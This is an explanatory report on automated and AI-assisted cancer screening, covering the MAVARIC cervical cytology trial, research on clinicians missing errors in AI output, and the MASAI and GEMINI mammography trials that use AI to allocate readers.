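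The FDA approved the new use in 1998. The supporting study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories and found fewer false negatives and false positives with AutoPap than with existing practice, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*. AutoPap could now mark up to a quarter of slides for "no further review", and a laboratory could report those slides as negative and file them unread. This approach, called rule-out, was first proposed for AI readings of mammograms decades later.

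AutoPap's successor, FocalPoint, kept this function and sorted the remaining slides into five groups by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. It could also direct a reader's microscope to ten small areas of a slide, called fields of view. A rival machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, showed 22 fields but did not rank or clear slides. With either machine, a reader who saw something suspicious in any field searched the whole slide.

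In guided reading, unlike rule-out, a person looks at part of every slide. Many early studies of these machines had weak designs. Some compared laboratories' results before and after they bought a machine, and many counted abnormal slide reports without checking whether the women had disease.

### Guided reading in the MAVARIC trial

MAVARIC, a trial by Kitchener and colleagues, tested both uses in a single large laboratory in Manchester. Between March 2006 and February 2009 they collected samples from 73,266 women, nearly all in routine screening, and analysed 72,837. They randomly assigned about a third of the slides to manual reading alone. The other 48,271 were read both manually and with machine guidance, and the worse result determined the woman's care. The manual readers did not know which slides would also be read with machine guidance.

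This paired design let the researchers count the confirmed lesions that each method had missed and the other had found. If either method found a significant abnormality, the woman went for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, and a biopsy where needed. Women with only minor abnormalities usually went only if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. The main measure was CIN2+, which covers moderate precancerous changes and anything worse, the level at which the programme treats women.

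| Confirmed CIN2+ lesions | Guided reading positive | Guided reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual reading positive** | 577 | 83 |
| **Manual reading negative** | 31 | 16 |

Manual reading detected 660 of the 707 lesions and guided reading detected 608, so the sensitivity of guided reading relative to manual reading was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). For the most serious category, CIN3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95. Guided reading had slightly better specificity, 97.3% against 96.8%, but Kitchener and colleagues judged that this did not make up for the lesions it missed.

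With guided reading, readers got through 60% to 80% more slides a day, but the machines cost enough that the total cost per lesion found was almost the same, at £2,892 for guided and £2,838 for manual reading. The researchers concluded that the NHS should not introduce guided reading.

The researchers re-examined 61 cases that guided reading had missed and manual reading had caught. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the reader, who had passed them, so the machines were not the main cause of the missed lesions. In a closer review of 39 such errors, the most common explanation was that the fields contained few cells. In seven cases, the abnormal cells lay near the edge of a field. Manual readers overlap their fields as they move across a slide, so cells at the edge of one view appear nearer the middle of the next. Readers who saw only selected fields also lost the context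 of the rest of the slide.

Boredom may have contributed. All five readers who used the machines strongly agreed that guided reading was more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading manually. Inexperience is a less likely explanation, because disagreements between the methods were spread evenly over the three years.

MAVARIC involved one laboratory and five readers, so the size of the loss may not apply elsewhere. Kitchener and colleagues discuss a Scottish evaluation in six laboratories that randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to manual or guided reading. It found high-grade abnormalities in 1.38% of manually read samples and 1.45% of those read with guidance, and its researchers considered guided reading safe. But MAVARIC was a stricter test of whether guided readers miss disease, because the Scottish laboratories did not read each slide both ways and the evaluation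 counted abnormal slide reports, not confirmed lesions.

### What the unread slides contained

The rule-out function did much better. FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) for no further review. All of them also had a full manual reading, so the researchers could see what a laboratory would have missed by leaving them unread. These slides contained 10 of the 321 confirmed CIN2+ lesions (3.1%), compared with about 70 expected in a random selection of the same size.

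The results were even better in routine screening. Eight of the ten lesions were on the 829 cleared slides from outside routine screening of women aged 25 to 64. Some of these slides were from women already under follow-up. The next table covers only the routine slides. Its last column gives the manual reading time per lesion in each group, at 5.35 minutes a slide.

| Machine's ranking | Routine slides | CIN2+ lesions | Share with a lesion | Reading hours per lesion |
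|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further review | 3,740 | 2 | 0.05% | 167 |
| Least suspicious fifth of the rest | 2,910 | 9 | 0.31% | 29 |
| Fourth fifth | 2,745 | 12 | 0.44% | 20 |
| Middle fifth | 2,717 | 20 | 0.74% | 12 |
| Second fifth | 2,708 | 27 | 1.00% | 9 |
| Most suspicious fifth | 2,411 | 152 | 6.30% | 1.4 |

Per minute of reading, the most suspicious slides contained more than 100 times as many lesions as the cleared ones. Yet the laboratory did not use the ranking to decide how carefully to read. Staff using FocalPoint spent about the same time on slides from all five ranked groups, between 3.2 and 3.4 minutes each.

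The usual rapid review by staff added little when applied to slides the machine had cleared. It took around 100 hours and flagged 26 slides, but none of the 26 women had anything worse than CIN1, a mild change that does not need treatment. The review missed all four CIN3+ lesions among the cleared slides. Rapid review is a good use of time on slides that a person has passed. One likely reason it found so little here is that the machine had already removed the slides with obvious abnormalities. With so few lesions left to find, chance could also explain much of the result.

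The evidence for leaving these slides unread has two weaknesses. Two lesions out of 222 is 0.9%, but with so few lesions the true share could plausibly be as high as 3%. The count also leaves out most lesions that both the machine and the manual reader missed, because women with negative results from both methods did not normally have a colposcopy. If people and machines tend to miss the same lesions, the cleared slides contained more disease than the trial could detect.

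Kitchener and colleagues nevertheless called the function very reliable and recommended considering it as a way to save staff time. They estimated that reading the cleared slides manually would be worthwhile only if the health service would pay at least £2,500 for each extra CIN2+ lesion found. That figure covers all the slides in the trial, and it would presumably be higher for routine slides alone, since they contained so few lesions.

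### HPV testing and the return of automation

Before many programmes could act on these findings, HPV testing made the question less pressing. Programmes in Britain and many other countries now test the sample for HPV first, and the laboratory examines the cells only if the virus is present. According to FDA staff, the US first approved an HPV test for routine screening in 2003.

Primary HPV testing is also a form of rule-out, but it uses a chemical test instead of the image-reading machine and leaves a much larger share of samples unread than FocalPoint did. Kitchener and colleagues expected about 15% of Manchester women with negative slides to have HPV, and about two-thirds of women with minor abnormalities tested positive. At those rates, fewer than a fifth of all women would still need someone to read their slides.

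Testing for HPV first also changes the mix of slides that the remaining readers see. Vaccination against HPV was expected to reduce CIN2+ by 60% to 70%, and Kitchener and colleagues worried that readers might become less vigilant as abnormal slides grew rarer. They predicted that HPV-first testing would keep the proportion of abnormal slides near its old level or raise it, partly because readers who know that a woman has the virus are more inclined to call her slide abnormal.

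Automation has since returned as AI that analyses digital images of whole slides. The clearest gain is speed. In *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* (2025), a pathologist averaged 137 seconds a slide with a microscope and 44 seconds with the AICyte system. Among the same 485 cases, the pathologist reported high-grade squamous lesions in 53 with AI and 48 without. *A bibliometric analysis and visualization of trends in cervical cancer screening technologies* (2026) cites a study of another system, Genius, in which the average time per case fell from 5.9 to 3.2 minutes.

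Those time savings are similar to the ones in MAVARIC, where faster readers overlooked abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. We cannot tell from the AICyte study whether the same would happen now. More than a third of its cases had a diagnosis of atypical glandular cells, so its pathologists were not searching through hundreds of normal slides for a rare abnormal one. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (2026), a review, reports accuracies of 80% to 100% for telling normal smears from cancerous ones, but cautions that many of the studies used old cases from a single centre.

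There is less evidence on the slides that AI would clear. In a 2020 study of 700,000 women in China, *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, human readers confirmed more than 99% of the results that AI had classed as normal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 93% of slides picked at random would be normal at England's rate of abnormal results, and agreement between a reader and an AI system cannot reveal the lesions that both missed.

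AI is also starting to read the slides left after HPV testing. *Closing the Automation Gap* (2025) tested software on slides stained for two proteins that help show which women with HPV need further examination. Across three studies, two of cervical samples and one of anal samples, the software matched the sensitivity of human readers and had better specificity. Its developers suggest using it first for quality control and later for assisted or fully automatic reading. With fully automatic reading, there would again be slides that no person reads, this time from women much more likely to have disease. In MAVARIC, about 1% of the cleared slides from outside routine screening contained a CIN2+ lesion, about 18 times the rate among the routine ones.

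## What reviewers miss when the AI is wrong

In the Manchester cervical trial, readers overlooked abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. A reviewer can also miss a fault because the machine did not point it out. This second kind of miss matters more for allocating review, because every fault in a low-risk pile is one the AI missed. Researchers measure the effect by giving reviewers machine advice with known errors.

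The early experiments used computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues compared readers with and without CAD. When CAD had failed to mark a cancer, readers using it reported a cancer in 21% of readings, compared with 46% for readers without it, according to *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023). In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reported that CAD slightly helped weaker readers with easy cancers but made the best readers miss more of the difficult ones.

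### Wrong suggestions at every level of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

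| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice. When the AI was wrong, they resisted its advice better than the other groups did but still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one.

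The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but it gives a poor estimate of the harm in practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, that its 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the gap between the last two columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A rating in the wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

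People defer to other people in much the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. The English second readers who disputed fewer recalls when they could see the first reader's decision may also have been deferring to the first reader.

### Cancers that the AI failed to mark

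*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared each reader's performance with and without a real AI system. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28 of them.

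| Type of case | Cases | Correct unaided | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 14 | 71% | 39% |
| No cancer, but the AI raised a false alarm | 14 | 21% | 39% |

The ten readers each found a median of ten of the 14 cancers unaided, but only five or six with the AI.

Oddly, false alarms from the AI made the readers more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when reading unaided, but only two did so with the AI. One likely reason is that each mark came with a score, and the readers may have taken the low scores as evidence that the marked spots were harmless.

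Both changes in the table are also towards fewer recalls, so the AI may have made readers more reluctant to recall anyone, regardless of what it marked. The AI session always came second, so having seen the cases before may also have affected the readers' decisions.

The eye tracking suggests that readers searched a little less with the AI. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib's explanation that reduced search effort left lesions undetected. But a 6% drop in that rate seems too small to explain why readers found only about half as many of these cancers with the AI. They probably also looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them.

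### Why a missing mark misleads more than a false one

A false mark directs the reader to one spot, which an experienced reader can inspect and reject in seconds. If the AI marks nothing, the reader can check it only by searching the whole image, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

People who check an existing reading show a similar but weaker asymmetry. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings by an AI system or a colleague. They reversed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). With so few missed cancers, chance could explain the gap.

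Less experienced readers have more trouble rejecting false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called only 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without AI.

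The advantage also seems to depend on the AI showing where to look. Bernstein and colleagues gave radiologists 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, with a simulated AI result of "Normal" or "Abnormal" but no location, so the radiologists had no particular spot to inspect and reject. Where the AI was wrong, false alarms rose from 51% to 86% and misses from 3% to 33%. The study included only five radiologists, and the AI was wrong on just eight healthy patients and four with cancer.

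A reader can reasonably treat a missing mark as evidence against cancer. In the earlier example of sorted mammograms, the low-risk pile held 16 cancers among 9,000 women. Under the signal detection rule, a reader who knows this should demand evidence of cancer about 4.5 times as strong as for an unsorted mammogram, and would then miss more of the 16 cancers.

This is a serious problem for a service that has a human read low-risk cases to catch the AI's misses. If readers found 71% of the 16 cancers, as Taib and colleagues' readers did unaided, they would find about 11, or one in every 790 readings. At 39%, they would find about six, or one in every 1,440. Laboratory percentages will not carry over exactly, but the comparison suggests that readers who are shown the AI's result could find little more than half as many of the cancers it missed. The low prevalence effect may account for part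 of this loss, since both depend on the reader expecting to find nothing.

### Errors in drafted messages

In text, the equivalent of a missing mark is a draft that reads well but leaves out something important. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and asked them to edit each one before "sending" it.

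Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI drafts and missed two-thirds of them on average. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

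At least 13 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, and at most nine sent the draft unchanged, so at least four edited it and still left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as evidence of careful review would therefore overestimate how carefully its reviewers check.

Biro and colleagues suggest that one cause was complacency, because most of the drafts were sound. Complacency may also lead people to approve a software agent's hundredth request without reading it. But the experiment had no group of doctors who wrote replies without drafts, so it cannot show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis on their own.

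Clinicians seem to be more selective in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians had used, against a comparison rate of 0.69. But a larger share of the remaining errors were subtle omissions, such as failing to direct the patient to urgent care.

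Research on medical notes supports the same conclusion. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts notes from conversations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

A polished draft may also discourage editing. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated summaries.

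Catching errors also takes review time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on research that used 146,000 patient conversations to evaluate AI drafts. If a doctor has to find and repair a mistake, the draft may save much less time than intended.

### The objection to error-rich tests

Experiments like these need many AI errors to measure an effect with only a few readers, and critics object that this exaggerates the harm. The objection is especially strong for the study by Taib and colleagues. Cancer was slightly more common among the cases that the AI classed as negative (14 of 20, or 70%) than among those it classed as positive (26 of 40, or 65%), so a reader who relied on the AI in the usual way was bound to do worse. In real screening, nearly all the women whom an AI classes as negative are healthy.

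Whether AI support finds more cancers overall depends on how much it helps with the ones that it marks. The gain and the loss balance when

**gain in sensitivity on marked cancers = loss in sensitivity on unmarked cancers × (share of cancers the AI misses ÷ share it marks)**

An AI can have a net benefit even if readers detect far fewer of the cancers it misses. In the eye-tracking study, the AI marked 65% of cancers, and readers' detection rate for unmarked cancers fell by 32 percentage points. At those figures, the detection rate for marked cancers must rise by 17 points to break even. With the same loss on unmarked cancers, the required gain is 8 points if the AI marks 80% of cancers and fewer than 4 if it marks 90%.

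Other evidence suggests that a net benefit is common. According to RSNA (2025), readers in a Dutch eye-tracking study led by Jessie Gommers detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This shift helps when the AI has marked the cancer but probably hurts when it has not. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a study in which AI raised the detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers than ordinary double reading.

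But when errors are rare, reviewers may catch fewer of those that do occur, because complacency tends to grow as a system becomes more reliable. Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study, warning that people used to a good system might overlook changes in its performance after a software update.

Surveys cannot show whether checking less is a mistake. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, published in October 2026, clinicians reported verifying about 70% of the content that AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the AI more tended to verify less, perhaps out of complacency, or perhaps because they sensibly concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong.

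The average benefit of AI support is also a poor guide to how well reviewers handle low-risk cases. AI support mainly helps reviewers find cancers that the AI marks, and it leads them to miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. A service could therefore find more cancers overall even if its reviewers catch very few of the AI's misses.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's result. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier experiments in which CAD marks did more harm when they appeared with the image than when they appeared after an initial decision. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that MASAI's readers examined each mammogram first without marks and then with any that were available. In Germany's PRAIM study, a warning appeared only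 after the reader had called a suspicious case normal.

This order works best if the AI can add findings but cannot persuade the reviewer to withdraw one. The reviewer then finishes searching before the absence of an AI mark can cut the search short. But reviewers must still read every case in full, so this order saves little time. They might also search less carefully if they know the AI will look second.

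Hiding low scores should help too, if readers treat them as reassurance. Taib's results are consistent with this, but the study did not compare displays with and without scores. Hiding the number may not be enough, because if the software marks only suspicious cases, readers will soon learn that an unmarked image has a low score. A service that wants an unbiased reading also has to withhold the marks, at least until the reader has decided, and avoid sorting cases into groups that reveal the score.

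Lowering the threshold for marks would leave fewer cancers unmarked but take more reading time. Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. The researchers want software companies to prioritize reducing missed cancers over reducing false alarms, without adding marks. But for a given AI system, a lower threshold normally means more marks, so reducing misses without adding marks would require a better system.

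Bernstein and colleagues tested a display in which the AI drew a box around any region it considered abnormal. Radiologists using it missed 21% of the cancers that the AI had called normal, compared with 33% when there were no boxes. The AI had not boxed these cancers, so the researchers suggest that boxes on other images left radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

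The other change was whether radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's record. When the AI had wrongly called an X-ray abnormal, they agreed with it 86% of the time if they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would be deleted. Perhaps they did not want a recorded disagreement with a machine that might turn out to be right. Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, but a service would need to do this carefully, because accountability may increase deference if the record makes disagreeing with the AI look risky.

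People with general training in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received AI suggestions with planted errors in three of six fictional cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group whose suggestions were error-free. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

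Practice on cases where the AI is known to be wrong is more specific, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 93% of warned participants later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. In the October 2026 survey, clinicians who had come across AI errors tended to check more thoroughly, but checking thoroughly would also lead them to find more errors. Dratsch's radiologists had the opposite preparation, seeing ten correct suggestions in a row. Practice on errors could also lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. In Wolfe's laboratory work, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detection and false alarms.

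Another approach is to give the AI and the reviewer separate roles. Sossavi and colleagues had the AI read first and a human check its reading. When the first reading was wrong, the checkers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a colleague. Telling the checkers whether the AI or a colleague had read first raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%, but most of the extra corrections were of false alarms. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

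Under a stricter separation, the AI and the human would judge each case independently, and a third person would settle disagreements. The human should then catch the AI's misses as often as they would if there were no AI. The service would have to pay for more arbitration, and the third person would still have to decide whether to trust the AI.

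## The MASAI trial of one reader for low risk and two for high risk

Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial used an AI system's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. They then showed the radiologists the score because they expected it to help. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to this scheme or to ordinary double reading. MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening.

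### How the protocol worked

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that software assigned each woman to one of the two groups after her mammogram. In the AI-supported group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

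Radiologists saw the score in the worklist and again beside the images. Transpara marked suspicious spots only on examinations scoring 8 or above. Radiologists turned these marks on only after reading the images without them. The riskiest 1% of examinations were flagged, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues.

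Only the radiologists decided whom to recall. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 490 examinations carried the flag. The default was to recall these women, but the radiologists recalled only 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer.

### Where the cancers were

Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI-supported group. The last column of this table uses their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, and leaves out consensus meetings.

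| AI score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women | Reading hours per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 (76.2%) | 6 (2.5%) | 0.2 | 102 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 (15.9%) | 30 (12.3%) | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 (7.2%) | 208 (85.2%) | 72.3 | 0.6 |

Transpara failed to score the other 306 examinations, which had ordinary double reading. The women with one reader made up 92% of the group and had 15% of the cancers, a prevalence of 1 per 1,000. Prevalence was about 74 times as high among the women with two readers.

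Even after the cut in readings, about two-thirds of those that remained were for women scoring 1 to 7, in whom radiologists found six cancers. Radiologists reading these women's mammograms found about a quarter as many cancers per hour as second readers add in England, where it takes about 25 hours of second reading to find one additional cancer.

These prevalences count only the cancers that screening found, and the single readers may have missed others. According to *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 92.7% of screen-detected cancers but only 40.0% of interval cancers received a 10 under Transpara-style scoring on the same 1-to-10 scale.

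If 60% of MASAI's interval cancers also scored below 10, counting them would roughly double cancer prevalence among women whose mammograms had one reader, to about 2 per 1,000.

### Interval cancers as the test of triage

When a single reader misses a cancer on a mammogram, the mistake goes unnoticed until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. The number of cancers found at screening therefore doesn't reveal how many a triage scheme has missed, and it can rise because the scheme finds harmless cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test, although no reader could have caught all of them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

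The full results come from two papers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers readings and detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

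| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

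Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no extra false alarms. The researchers counted readings rather than minutes, and the time saved was probably less than 44% because nearly all the readings they removed were of mammograms that looked normal.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the scheme narrowly passed. The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%, but Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction.

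The 20% margin is a judgement about how many more interval cancers would be acceptable in return for the time saved. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Screening that many women with AI saves about 2,600 readings, or 52 hours at 50 readings an hour. Considering interval cancers alone, the margin therefore allowed one more for each 52 hours of radiologists' time saved.

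Single reading could also have added interval cancers among women with low scores without changing the overall rate, if the marks prevented as many among women with high scores. Women scoring 1 to 7 had one reader instead of two and no marks, while women scoring 10 had two readers and marks. A service that adopted single reading without the marks therefore could not rely on MASAI's result.

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. If the AI-supported group had still had 93 interval cancers alongside the 338 cancers found at screening, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and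 the value of that part depends on whether those cancers mattered.

### Fewer readers or better-informed ones

No woman in the AI-supported group had more routine readings than a woman in the control group. High-risk cases had two readers in both groups, so the 76 additional cancers cannot have come from moving readers to those cases. Unless chance explains the gain, the radiologists must have been better at finding cancer in the readings they did.

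Several changes could have helped the radiologists. The marks showed them where to look, the scores and separate worklists indicated when cancer was likely, and the flag meant they should recall by default. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to bias radiologists toward recalling women on the high-risk list and against recalling those on the low-risk list. This shift in criterion is appropriate under signal detection theory when prevalence differs so much between two lists. But the trial had only two groups, and the AI-supported group got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

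Other studies suggest that showing readers the AI's findings raised detection more than using AI to sort cases did. Hernström and colleagues discuss a Spanish programme that showed both readers the AI's scores and marks and kept double reading for everyone. Detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, though recalls also rose, from 6.2% to 6.6%. In Swedish and Hungarian studies that used AI mainly to send extra cases for discussion, detection rose by only 4% to 5%.

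*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found a similar pattern. Schemes that used AI for triage found 2% more cancers than conventional reading (95% confidence interval from 2% fewer to 7% more). MASAI was the clear outlier, with 20% more in its interim results. In the two studies where radiologists saw the AI's marks as they read, detection was 31% higher, but the interval ran from 10% lower to 91% higher.

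The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the triage studies were simulations that applied a new rule to radiologists' old decisions, so they could not have shown radiologists reading better. The researchers also set the thresholds to preserve the programme's existing detection rate, so a near-zero change in detection is unsurprising. To separate the effects of triage and marks properly, a trial would need four groups: triage only, marks only, both, and neither.

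### Overdiagnosis and the limits of one trial

The two groups were random samples of the same population, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. After two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI-supported group and 355 in the control group. Some of the 65 extra cancers may have counterparts in the control group that a later screening will find. Others may be overdiagnosed, and chance could account for part of the gap. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the control group should catch up in the next round of screening.

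Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Hernström and colleagues stress that the AI-supported group had no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless. It had 12 more high-grade and nine more intermediate-grade cases. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade, and some of those might never have caused symptoms.

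The interval cancer results are more encouraging. Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). These are descriptive comparisons of small numbers, but we would expect such differences if some of the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous ones caught in time.

All the readings were done at one centre, with one AI product, Transpara, and one make of mammography machine. Another product's scores could sort women less well, and a score of 10 has no fixed meaning outside Transpara. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms, and only those with at least two years in breast imaging could read the single-reader list.

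Readers' experience matters because the scheme produces many flags that they have to reject. MASAI's radiologists kept false alarms from rising while recalling only about 2% of women, roughly half the English rate. Less experienced readers might recall many more of the flagged women, though they might also improve with practice, as MASAI's radiologists perhaps did. The gain in detection rose from 20% in the interim results to 29% by the end, and Hernström and colleagues suggest the increase could reflect growing familiarity with the AI.

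### Seventeen schemes on the same women

A randomised trial can test only one or two ways of allocating readers. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen compared 17 of them on the same 10,889 women (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*). Every woman had ordinary double reading by people who could not see the results of Mia, the AI system running in the background.

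One of the 17 schemes was used live. For the other 16, the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened. In the live scheme, when Mia flagged for recall a woman whom the readers had not recalled, two or three senior readers looked at her images again with the suspicious regions outlined. They reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that double reading had found.

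GEMINI's triage rule differed from MASAI's. The first reader judged every case, and the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first. In a more cautious version, it did so only when both passed the case. The table compares the main schemes with ordinary double reading, assuming one person does each extra review.

| Scheme | Human readings | Women recalled | Known cancers missed (of 117) |
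|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | – | – | 11 |
| No second reader if AI and first reader agree | −44% | −5.8% | 12 |
| No second reader if both pass the case | −37% | −12.2% | 11 |
| Double reading plus an extra review of AI flags (live) | +6% | +11.3% | 0 |
| The same, with a higher threshold for flags | +4% | +9.3% | 1 |
| No second reader if both pass the case, plus extra review | −31% | −0.8% | 0 |
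| Three variants of the last scheme with higher thresholds | −33% to −36% | −2.9% to −5.6% | 1–2 |

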